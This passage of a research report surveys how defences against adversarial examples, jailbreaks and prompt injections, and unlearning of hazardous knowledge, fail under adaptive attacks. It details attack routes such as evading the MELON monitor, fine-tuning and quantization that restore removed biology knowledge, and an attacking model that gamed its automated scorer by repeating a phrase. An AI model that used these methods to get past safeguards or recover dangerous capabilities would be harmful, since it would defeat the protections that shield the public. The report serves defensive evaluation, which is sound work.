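| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the picture from clean patches, and similar changes | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the picture first | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training, which appears in the second row, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. Adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy, so adding thermometer encoding weakened the defense. The developers had trained the combined model against an attack that the encoding obstructed, and the model never learned to resist a better attack.

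Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack's failure is not evidence of robustness. An attacker with full access can do anything an outsider can, so full access should never give worse results. But in the thermometer developers' own tests, pictures designed to fool a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while their full-access attack left it at 80%. An attack is also suspect if random guessing finds adversarial examples that it missed, or if it still fails with no limit on changes to the picture. The later binarization test applies similar reasoning by trying the attack on a target known to be breakable.

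Unlearning can obstruct a search in much the same way, as RMU did until Łucki and colleagues adapted the automated prompt search to it.

### Developers who had tried adaptive attacks

In 2017, almost no researchers followed the advice to test defences with adaptive attacks, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed. Most added no robustness. The developers had already tested almost all of these defences with adaptive attacks of their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, so the developers could have found the same weaknesses themselves.

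Developers often tested a new defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without adapting the attack. One defence added random noise to each picture and flagged the picture if the classifier's scores then changed unusually. Its developers tried an attack that made altered pictures resistant to noise, and reported that the defence detected 71.4% of altered pictures. But their attack also left the classifier unusually confident, which helped the defence detect the pictures. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for altered pictures whose scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another category. The simplest version of the defence detected 17% of these, and none once the attack also accounted for the noise.

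Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately disrupts the gradient. At each layer, the network keeps only the largest signals and sets the rest to zero, which makes the loss jump as the picture changes. Its developers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for a version that also used adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random variations of the picture at each step of their attack, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

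### A standard suite, and where it falls short

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. In the same year, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that a fixed suite could still be effective. AutoAttack runs four attacks with no settings to adjust and counts a model as fooled on a picture if any of the four succeeds. Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 published models without random components were less accurate than their developers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8.

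The suite worked because its attacks failed on different models. On one model, an attack using the standard loss left accuracy at 89%, while another using a different loss cut it to zero. A tester who ran only the first attack would have called this model one of the most robust ever built.

AutoAttack was also weak against k-Winners-Take-All, leaving a model from that paper with 18.5% accuracy, compared with 0.16% after the tailored attack, though the two teams may have tested different networks. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), a public leaderboard of more than 120 defences lists the best known result for each one beside its AutoAttack result, which allows for attacks that do better. An attack suite for removed capabilities similarly needs a standard part, so that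 models can be compared, and a part that the red team designs for the specific model.

### Twelve defences for language models

Defences for language models went through much the same cycle. Some aim to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Others aim to stop prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve such defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

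Their automated attacks repeatedly propose prompts, score the results, keep the best and revise them. In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model gets five tries per session and is trained further on what worked. In the search version, a language model rewrites promising prompts from a growing pool, with up to 800 queries per task. They also used a gradient-based search on one defence and ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat some of the defences for $20,000 in prizes.

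| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90–94% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
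| Check that the attacker doesn't know about | MELON | 95% |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, also failed in every case, although its test used a different measure. The figures come from several benchmarks and models, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand because their automated scoring could be fooled. In one case, the attacking model learned to get high scores by repeating a phrase many times.

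On 29 scenarios that both the search and the competitors tried, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Much of the human advantage therefore came from having many different people try.

The same seems to hold for automated attackers. In the 2026 benchmark *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li used three leading language models to attack AI agents in 21 scenarios. Together, the three models found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one found alone.

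### Why the original tests looked convincing

Many developers tested their defences only on a fixed set of attacks that others had already published. In one benchmark, the fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, while the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded on 75% of the same tasks. The fixed attacks also never succeeded when any of seven defences was added, so they couldn't distinguish a defended model from an undefended one. The search could, and its success rate ranged from 47% to 81% depending on the defence.

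Attacks that ignore the defence are also weaker than they could be, and tests of the defence MELON give a fairly clean measure of the difference. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions. A search with no knowledge of this check succeeded 76% of the time on one model. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model a description of MELON, it found instructions that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

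Other weaknesses went unnoticed because the original tests used too few attack steps or restarts. One randomised defence in the 2018 study had been tested with only a single-step attack. k-Winners-Take-All had been tested with 20 to 40 steps and no restarts, although restarts often cut accuracy by a further 10 points or more. But adding steps doesn't make up for a badly chosen attack. Tramèr and colleagues first ran the standard attack on k-Winners-Take-All for 400 steps, and it found adversarial examples only by luck.

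It can be hard to tell whether an attacker did better by adapting or just by trying more often. Jain and colleagues report that attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on their first turn, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time when they had 15 rounds and could see the earlier replies. Repeated tries could produce a similar increase without any adapting, since an attacker with a 1% chance on each of 15 independent tries would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to compare 15 adaptive rounds with 15 fresh attempts.

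Finally, most developers tested their own defences. They know them best, and Nasr and colleagues advise them to try to break them by hand. However, developers hope attacks will fail, so they have little reason to ask why one did. The developers of the random-resizing defence dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran an attack of that kind, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

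Developers can still test their own defences honestly. One of the two defences that survived the 2018 study came from developers who had used a strong attack and claimed only 16% accuracy, close to the 15% that Athalye and colleagues measured. Their more careful testing led to a less impressive claim, which may partly explain why such claims are rare.

The order of a red team's work also matters. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one designed after the developer has fixed every detail of the defence. If the developer changes the model in response to the results, the old attacks are no longer adaptive, and the red team has to design new ones.

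### Is the record a fair sample?

Researchers who publish attacks on defences tend to choose ones they expect to break, and failed attempts are less likely to become papers. The published record could therefore make defences look weaker than they usually are.

Nasr and colleagues broke all twelve of the language-model defences they tested, but this is weak evidence of what share of all defences would fall. They left out of their search experiments defences that fix an AI agent's plan before it reads any untrusted material, because their attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen. Such defences suit only some tasks and make the agent less useful, but they do block the attack.

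Tramèr and colleagues picked their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas and chose only one from any group they believed would fail in the same way, so the thirteen are not a random sample. They report that they published every evaluation they began, which rules out hidden failures.

Two of the studies come closer to a fair sample. Athalye and colleagues tested every defence at one conference that met their criteria, and seven of the nine failed at least partly. One of the seven was a method of analysing adversarial examples that its authors had not intended as a defence. Croce and Hein tested a much broader set of models, although some developers never supplied theirs. Almost all the models did worse than claimed, but 36 of the 49 lost 10 points or less, including one that lost nothing. The attacks in that study weren't tailored to each model, so the true losses were probably larger.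 About a quarter of the models failed seriously under a good standard suite, and about three quarters of the defences did under tailored attacks. Both figures describe image classifiers from 2020 or earlier, but either is high enough that a developer's own clean test result should not be treated as conclusive.

Adversarial training is the main exception. The best-known version, by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, had a reported accuracy of 47.04% on CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack reduced it only to 44.04%. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) still counted adversarial training among the few defences that keep any advantage under adaptive attack. Adversarial training generates new attacks against the model throughout training. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign also trained on attacks, but their developers prepared the attacks in advance, and the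 models failed against new ones. Even Mądry's version gives only limited protection against kinds of alteration it didn't train on.

For a few image classifiers, researchers can also check an attack against a mathematical guarantee. One MNIST model has a proven accuracy of at least 93.32% under attack, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two, so AutoAttack's estimate was at most 0.64 percentage points too high. Unlearning has no such guarantee to check an attack against.

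### Blocking a behaviour and removing a capability

Almost all of these defences were meant to block something the model could still do. A jailbreak defence leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, so there is always something for a better attack to find. Removal is meant to eliminate the capability itself. If it works, even the best possible attack will fail, however often attacks have beaten other defences.

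The record therefore applies most directly to methods that only suppress a capability. Nasr and colleagues list unlearning among the fields in which later attacks regularly overturned claims of success, and re-evaluations of tamper-resistant models have found similar problems. The record applies much less to data filtering, which leaves little hidden knowledge for a better attack to find.

Developers have used circuit breaking both to remove knowledge and to defend against jailbreaks. Che and colleagues used it to remove biology knowledge, and their input-space attacks recovered almost nothing. But when Nasr and colleagues attacked it as a jailbreak defence, their trained attacker succeeded every time using prompts alone. This suggests that the low recovery in the biology test reflected the particular prompts used, and that an attack designed for circuit breaking might have recovered more.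 It doesn't prove that better prompts would recover the biology knowledge, because the models and tasks were different.

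## Deciding in advance what counts as recovery

Two teams can run the same attack on the same model and disagree about whether it worked because they score the answers differently. Łucki and colleagues used their adapted prompt search to bring a model treated with RMU back to 53.9% on the WMDP biology questions, counting the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, also reported 53.9% with that scoring, but only 26.3% when they checked the answers the model wrote out. A critic could quote the higher figure and the developer the lower one. Agreeing on a scoring method is much easier before anyone knows which one helps their side.

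### What to write down

A claim like "the model no longer knows dangerous biology" is too vague for any attack to refute. A testable version needs several more parts, shown here with made-up examples.

| Part of the claim | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Capability | Knowledge of the virology topics that the developer removed |
| Measure | Accuracy on 868 four-option questions, by letter and by written answer |
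| Access | The attacker has the weights |
| Budget | 1,000 training examples and 5,000 steps per attack, with 20 combinations of settings |
| Comparator | Three similar models that never saw the material, given the same attacks |
| Recovery | A score at least 5 points above the best comparator |
| General ability | Before the attack, at most 3 points below the original model on MMLU |

The measure needs the most care, because a capability can come back in one format and not in another. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned treated models and scored them by the letter they chose, the models regained roughly their original accuracy. Recovery was much weaker when the score depended on which answer's full text the model gave the highest probability, especially for models treated with NPO. They also tried a memorisation detector, which looks for the shortest addition to a prompt that produces the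 right answer. On this test, RMU and NPO both seemed to have removed a little of the capability when the model only had to pick a letter, but NPO seemed to have made the model more likely to succeed than before treatment when it had to write the answer.

Feng and colleagues conclude that tests should reflect how people will use the model, a principle they call downstream task awareness, and they recommend reporting results for each format. Both formats matter for dangerous knowledge, because letter answers are the more sensitive sign that some of it remains in the weights, while written answers are closer to what an attacker can use. Łucki and colleagues had noticed the same gap between formats. Their best prompts restored most of the accuracy on letter answers but did not always restore the model's ability to hold a conversation.

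An attacker's access can extend beyond prompting the model or having its weights. Łucki and colleagues assumed that the attacker also had a copy of the model from before unlearning, which a developer may never have released. However, they also built a version of their direction-cancelling attack that works without that copy.

The budget should also specify when the tester reads the score. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, fine-tuned unlearned models on texts that varied in how closely they related to the removed topic, and found that more closely related text restored more of the removed knowledge. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, noticed that the sets of text differed in size, so one pass through each gave some models more training steps than others. They repeated the experiment with equal numbers of steps and recorded the best score during training, and most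 of the advantage of related text disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much knowledge as text about Harry Potter. Using the best score seems right for a safety test, since an attacker can stop training whenever the model works best.

Łucki and colleagues consider unlearning to have failed if at least one method recovers "significant accuracy" without teaching the model the answers. They didn't need to define "significant" numerically, because RMU models recovered to within three points of their original accuracy. Results for newer unlearning methods are more borderline, and a tester who hasn't set a numerical threshold can count them as recovery or not.

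The last row of the table guards against mistaking a broken model for a secure one. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning attack on 11 treated versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy rose by 27 points for RMU, while versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. The collapsed versions would look the most secure if they were judged only by the rise in accuracy.

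### When the attack supplies the answer

Soft tokens are the clearest case of an attack that supplies the information it appears to recover. A language model first converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 2 7B). An attacker who has the weights can skip the words and adjust such numbers directly until the model gives the desired reply. Researchers had used this attack to extract supposedly unlearned facts and took its success as evidence that unlearning had failed.

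Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, added the necessary control, a model that was never taught the facts being tested. They used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, an ordinary copy of Llama 2 can't have learned anything about them. The researchers tested this model, a copy trained on the invented facts, and seven copies that had learned the facts and then gone through different unlearning methods. For each question, they searched for soft tokens that produced the correct answer, and doubled the number of tokens whenever the search failed after 3,000 steps.

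| Llama 2 7B | Average number of soft tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Never taught the facts | 3.07 |
| Taught the facts | 2.95 |
| Taught, then unlearned by one of seven methods | 3.06 to 3.40 |

The attack took about as much effort to extract the facts from a model that had never learned them as from one that had. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the reported p-values imply that the test could have missed a difference of about one token. The conclusion doesn't depend on this comparison, because Chen, Xu and colleagues also got the models to produce strings of random characters, which no model could have learned. One soft token was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400.

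The search for soft tokens compares the model's reply with the right answer, so the tokens can end up encoding that answer. The attack therefore can't show that the answer came from the model, and an attacker who already has the answer doesn't need the model. A fairer version would train one set of soft tokens on some questions and test it on others, so that the test answers are never used in the search.

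### Teaching without seeing the answers

Fine-tuning can raise a model's test accuracy without recovering any knowledge, even when the test answers are kept out of the attack. Feng and colleagues found this with TOFU, a benchmark about fictional people, which they turned into 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose significantly, even though its training examples didn't mention the people in the test questions and it had no other way to learn about them. Presumably it picked up habits of the question writer, such as what a wrong option tends to look like. A similar rise in an unlearned model would therefore be poor evidence of hidden knowledge.

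They make a related argument about prompts. The prompt search by Łucki and colleagues produced a prefix of 100 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so the prefix can carry

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

Writing down the correct option for 55% of roughly 1,300 four-option questions takes

$$1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}$$

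The prefix could in principle hold the answers, but Łucki and colleagues optimised it on only six questions. The search had no obvious way to write into the prefix answers it never saw.

Feng and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on the biology test until it had memorised the questions, optimised a prefix on that model using seven of them, and then gave the prefix to an ordinary copy of the model. The copy's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They read this as evidence that a prefix can inject knowledge, but the prefix could equally have helped the copy use biology it had already learned, since an ordinary Llama model is trained on plenty of biology. Under either explanation, the prefix raised the score of a model that had never undergone unlearning by about 14 points, so a rise of that size in an unlearned model need not mean that the attack reversed any of the unlearning.

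These results lead Feng and colleagues to their other principle, minimal information injection, which is that an attack should add as little knowledge as possible. They recommend that testers state an injection budget, the most information an attack may add. Their experiments cover few unlearning methods and only academic benchmarks, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

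Counting the bits in a prompt gives only a ceiling. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure what a model absorbs during fine-tuning:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \ell_i - L_{\text{final}} \right)$$

$\ell_i$ is the model's loss on training example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose two models both start by guessing among four options, which gives a loss of 2 bits, and both finish at 0.4 bits. The first reaches 0.4 bits within four examples, with losses of 2.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and absorbs 2.2 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples and absorbs about 800 bits. Their losses are the same before and after training, but the first model probably had the capability already, whereas the second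 probably had to learn it.

The "probably" is needed because a single example can sometimes reveal a whole rule, as Donoway and colleagues point out. Their paper is theoretical and uses toy models, so a red team can't learn from it how many bits are too many.

### Attacks that teach very little

A tester can also choose the fine-tuning data so that it can't give away the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal: the weights after unlearning should be no different, on average, if the fact had been different. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 and not in 1948, a model that has truly lost the date would have ended up with the same weights. In symbols,

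$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $U(\theta)$ is the set of weights after unlearning, and $I$ is the information that each carries about the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with an attack. They collect facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. If unlearning only suppressed the model's use of this kind of knowledge, retraining should restore it for all the facts, including those in the test. If unlearning erased the facts, retraining on four fifths of them does not help the model recall the rest.

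They tried this on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and a form of gradient ascent. Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after the attack divided by the original model's accuracy after the same attack. For facts the model learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning left general performance largely intact.

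They also checked whether the attack could teach a model new facts. They assigned random birthdays to made-up people and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. The best score was 31.2%, against 25% for guessing. Some of that gap may be luck, since they report the highest result, so the attack taught the model next to nothing. The same check is impossible for the dates of famous events, because every large language model has been trained on text about them.

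Invented facts make the control easy but the test less realistic. To test unlearning on the birthdays, Deeb and Roger first had to fine-tune the model on them, and facts learned this way were much easier to remove. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, which is close to complete removal because guessing alone would give at least 25%. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which also teach invented facts by fine-tuning, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

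Deeb and Roger's attack also needs independent facts, so it doesn't suit a skill such as coding, where learning one part helps with others. It could fail, too, if a model hid each fact separately. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a model by training it to hide some birthdays while still giving others. The training cut accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. That result is encouraging for the attack, but a developer might find a way of hiding facts that withstands it better.

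The ten unrelated examples that Łucki and colleagues used revealed even less of the removed material, and training on 1,000 such examples fully restored the capability in all three of their treated models. They also trained on five examples from the removed material, which gave 62.4% for RMU. Feng and colleagues cite that figure as the result of training on unrelated examples, but the correct figure is 61.6%. The difference is tiny, though only the 61.6% comes from data chosen to avoid teaching the model the removed material.

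### What later work changed

These results are from 2024, and newer methods do better on both tests. Xiao and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's design in 2026. On the biology questions, retraining raised RMU's score from 26.7% to 49.8%, but raised the score of their best combination of methods only from 22.8% to 26.4%. The original model scored 64.0%. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) takes a similar approach and reports that an attacker who has part of the removed material recovers little beyond that part.

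The test with unrelated examples has become less informative. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that unrelated examples did not bring back its models' knowledge, while a few related ones brought back all of it. A red team that ran only the unrelated examples would have passed those models. The paper also suggests an alternative that still avoids teaching the model the answers, because fine-tuning on removed material from either biology or cybersecurity also restored answers in the other field. Virology papers contain nothing about software exploits, so the model must have kept that knowledge.

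The meaning of "unrelated" also matters. Yoon, Hong and colleagues unlearned the names of TOFU authors, then fine-tuned on one of two sets of questions. The first set covered other facts about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second covered the names of different authors, in the same form as the removed questions. The second set recovered more of the removed names under all three unlearning methods, and in one case it recovered names when the first set recovered none. The names were impossible to guess and the scoring required the full name, so the fine-tuning questions can't have taught them. This is a reason for red teams to fine-tune on examples that share the form of the removed material but none of its content.

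Training examples in the same format as the test can still teach test-taking habits, as Phi-1.5 showed. A model that had never learned the biology might learn from four fifths of the WMDP questions that the longest answer is often right, then apply that trick to the rest. Xiao and colleagues' best model stayed at 26.4% after the same training, so the trick may not be that easy to learn from their filtered questions, but training a model that had never learned the biology would have tested this more directly.

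### Excess recovery

When an attack might teach, the tester can run it on a never-taught comparator as well and subtract the result. Excess recovery is the attacked model's score minus the comparator's score after the same attack:

$$E = S_{\text{treated, attacked}} - S_{\text{comparator, attacked}}$$

In this invented example, both models start near the level of guessing.

| | Before the attack | After the attack | Raw rise |
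|---|---|---|---|
| Treated model | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Never-taught comparator | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

The excess recovery is 0.57 − 0.40 = 0.17. The raw rise of 0.31 overstates how much the treated model had kept, because the attack also raised the comparator's score by 0.14, and the comparator started without the capability.

The raw rise has another flaw, which shows up in the cybersecurity results of Xiao and colleagues. Under attack, one combination of methods went from 20.2% to 37.2%, a rise of 17.0 points, and another went from 31.7% to 43.3%, a rise of 11.6. The raw rise ranks the second as more robust, even though its attacked model answers more questions correctly. The first combination's score started below chance, which made its rise larger and suggests that its training had steered the model away from right answers. Excess recovery avoids this flaw because it doesn't use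 the starting score.

Comparing the models before the attack is no substitute, because models that behave alike can learn a capability at different speeds. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small model on English and Korean and a comparator on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the comparator's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean text for 500 steps, it learned Korean much faster than the comparator did. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the comparator.

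This experiment also shows why the amount of training matters. With enough Korean text, the comparator would catch up and the excess would fall towards zero, even though the treated model had kept the language. With too little, neither model would improve. Lee and colleagues therefore plotted the whole course of relearning, using the learning rate that worked best for the attacker at each point. A red team should do the same and tune the settings separately for each model, since those that suit the treated model may not suit the comparator.

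Excess recovery can be negative. *UNO* (2025) gave unlearned image generators and a retrained control the same 50 training steps on 20 examples of the removed content. For handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced less of the removed digit than the control did, but for photographs of faces, every one produced more of the removed feature. These were single runs, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. A negative result means that the treated model is harder to teach than one that never learned the content, not that the removal was better than perfect. The cause might be real resistance or just damage to the model.

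The 0.17 in the example also has a margin of error, which is about 0.11 either way with 157 test questions, the size of the test sets that Deeb and Roger used, and about 0.05 with 868. A team that wants to detect an excess of 5 points can't do it with 157 questions, and it is better to find that out before the attack.

Never-taught models also differ from one another. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) retrained ten image classifiers without the removed category, changing only the random seed, to see how much their internal activations varied. They then resampled the ten models 10,000 times and checked how often an unlearned model fell outside the range. They recorded a trace if this happened at least 95% of the time, no trace if it happened 5% of the time or less, and an inconclusive result otherwise. They state that finding no trace does not certify complete forgetting.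 The same rule would work just as well for scores after an attack, and agreeing on an "inconclusive" category in advance makes it harder to present a borderline result as a pass.

Comparators are hard to get. Retraining a large model without the material costs as much as the original training. The filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues are among the few public comparators of useful size. A developer without a comparator can train small ones to estimate roughly how much an attack teaches, or test on independent facts, where a model that was never taught them should score close to guessing. Neither is as good as a matched comparator, because a small model may learn more slowly than a large one and supposedly independent facts may share clues.

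### Does it matter where the capability came from?

If a developer says that a method erased certain knowledge, an attack that teaches the model that knowledge again doesn't contradict the claim. Someone auditing the claim should therefore look at the 0.17 in the invented example.

Someone assessing misuse may care more about the 0.57, because a person with a model that can help make a weapon is dangerous whether the model retained that capability or was newly trained to have it. If a few dollars of fine-tuning can teach the capability to any model, proving that this one had lost it provides little reassurance about misuse.

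Published papers disagree about which standard to use. Ren and colleagues suggest that privacy law may demand real removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may require only that the model doesn't reveal it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* calls for true forgetting of hazardous knowledge but accepts suppression for copyrighted text. Much of the disagreement depends on what access the attacker has. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not strictly require removal, but they prefer to test for removal anyway because direct tests of whether knowledge is "hard enough to access" have tended to make models look safer than they are.

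The distinction is still useful for assessing misuse because it affects how much an attacker needs. Donoway and colleagues argue that bringing out a hidden capability may take very little data and computing, while teaching a new one takes more, and the amount is easier to predict. A few harmless examples, which anyone can write, may bring out hidden virology knowledge, but to teach a model virology an attacker has to find virology texts and know which ones are good.

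The misuse assessor therefore needs to compare the cost of each route to the same capability. Suppose that reaching a score of 0.57 costs $300 starting from the treated model, $2,000 from the never-taught comparator and $50 from another model that anyone can download. The treated model fails the removal audit because retraining it costs far less than training the comparator. Yet releasing it adds little danger for now, since a sensible attacker would start from the $50 model. If the cheapest alternative cost $5,000 instead, releasing the treated model would make the capability far cheaper to get.

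This comparison can be abused, because every developer can point to some other model as the easier starting point. If they all do, none of them has a reason to remove a capability. The alternatives also change as companies release or withdraw models, so the written claim should name the model used for comparison and the date. It should also report the resources needed to recover the capability from the treated model.

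## Choosing attacks that cover different routes to recovery

A written claim specifies the attacker's access and budget, but the red team still has to choose its attacks. The choice matters because a model can withstand one kind of attack and fail completely against another. Measuring coverage reveals such gaps only if someone has written a good list of the kinds of attack.

### Drawing up the list

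Nobody can count the ways to get a capability out of a language model, whereas software testers have a ready-made list in the lines of a program. A red team can build its own list by starting with what an attacker can change (the text the model reads, its activations or its weights) and dividing these further using published attacks, which gives roughly nine routes.

| Route | What the attacker does | Access needed |
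|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Rewords a single request, by hand or with an automated search | Any user |
| Conversation | Works towards the answer over several turns | Any user |
| Supplied documents | Puts relevant text in the prompt | Any user |
| Activations | Changes the model's internal signals | Weights |
| Pruning | Deletes the weights that matter least | Weights |
| Quantization | Stores the weights less precisely | Weights |
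| Fine-tuning on related data | Trains on the removed material or something close to it | Weights or a fine-tuning service |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated data | Trains on anything else | Weights or a fine-tuning service |
| Combinations | Uses two or more routes together | Depends on the routes |

Quantization can undo unlearning that changed the weights only slightly, though people mostly use it to run models on cheaper hardware. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33 and quantization rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.3 and the change is lost. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) identified this risk. Training with a higher learning rate, which changes the weights more, showed promise as a remedy but could also damage the model.

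Another team could reasonably divide the routes differently. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions needing several steps of reasoning often recovered unlearned knowledge more easily than direct questions did. That is a reason to split "prompts" in two. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) has separate groups for requests in another language and for requests that mix a removed subject with one the model should still know. Che and colleagues also tried translated requests and prompts with many worked examples, but left both out of their suite because neither worked on their models.

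These choices change the coverage figure. A suite with one prompt search and one fine-tuning attack on related data covers both routes on a list that has only "input-space" and "tampering", but only two of the nine routes on the list above.

A sensible rule is to list two attacks separately if some known model withstands one but not the other. Supplying documents in the prompt is listed separately from fine-tuning because it worked on the filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues, which had resisted long fine-tuning. The rule depends on what researchers have tried so far, so the list needs a date and regular updates.

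### What a prompts-only suite misses

Che and colleagues ran the most useful comparison of routes to recovery so far. They used eight methods to remove biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B Instruct and saved eight versions of the model at intervals during each method's training. They ran 11 attacks on each of 65 models, which were these 64 versions and one publicly released TAR model.

Five of these were input-space attacks: three automated searches for useful strings of text, one attack in which another language model proposed and revised prompts, and one prompt written by hand. Of the six tampering attacks, one altered the numerical form of the prompt, one altered the activations in an inner layer, one pruned 15% of the weights, and three fine-tuned the model. One of the fine-tuning attacks used Wikipedia text. The other two used biology papers; one updated all the weights, and the other trained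 a small add-on, a technique called LoRA. Che and colleagues designed every attack to work on any question, so that no attack could just encode the answer to a particular question.

The table gives biology scores for the best version from some of the methods. RepNoise pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise, and ELM trains the model to answer like someone who doesn't know the subject.

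| Method | Before attack | After best input-space attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A red team that used only prompts would have found an 8-point recovery for RMU, while the best tampering attack recovered 31 points. The 8 points might overstate the prompts' effect, since the best prompt also raised the untreated model's score by 5 points. For five of the eight methods, no prompt recovered more than 2 points, but tampering recovered at least 33 points for four of those five. The exception was TAR, which had badly damaged the model.

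Testing with prompts alone would also have ranked the methods wrongly for an attacker who has the weights. Circuit breaking looks safer than RMU after the best prompt (28% against 34%) but less safe after the best tampering attack (66% against 57%).

A single fine-tuning step on 64 harmless biology texts raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step can't have taught the models that much, so they must still have had most of the knowledge.

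On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input-space attack. Che and colleagues then made a harder comparison, using an input-space attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Only the institute's staff on the project could see this attack. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. On the other five, the institute's prompts recovered more, so a red team should include prompt attacks even when the attacker has the weights.

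### Why three components don't mean three attacks

Che and colleagues also measured how much the 11 attacks overlapped. They made a table with a row for each model, a column for each attack, and the rise in biology score in each cell. They gave more weight to models that had lost the biology knowledge without losing much else. Then they ran a principal component analysis, which finds a few patterns that account for most of the differences between rows. If the results of two attacks always rose and fell together, one number per model would describe both. Here, three numbers per model accounted for 89% of the variation across all 11 attacks.

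The success rates of the five input-space attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so running all five reveals little more than running one or two. The tampering attacks correlated more weakly, both with one another and with the input-space attacks. The largest component mostly separated the two biology fine-tuning attacks from everything else.

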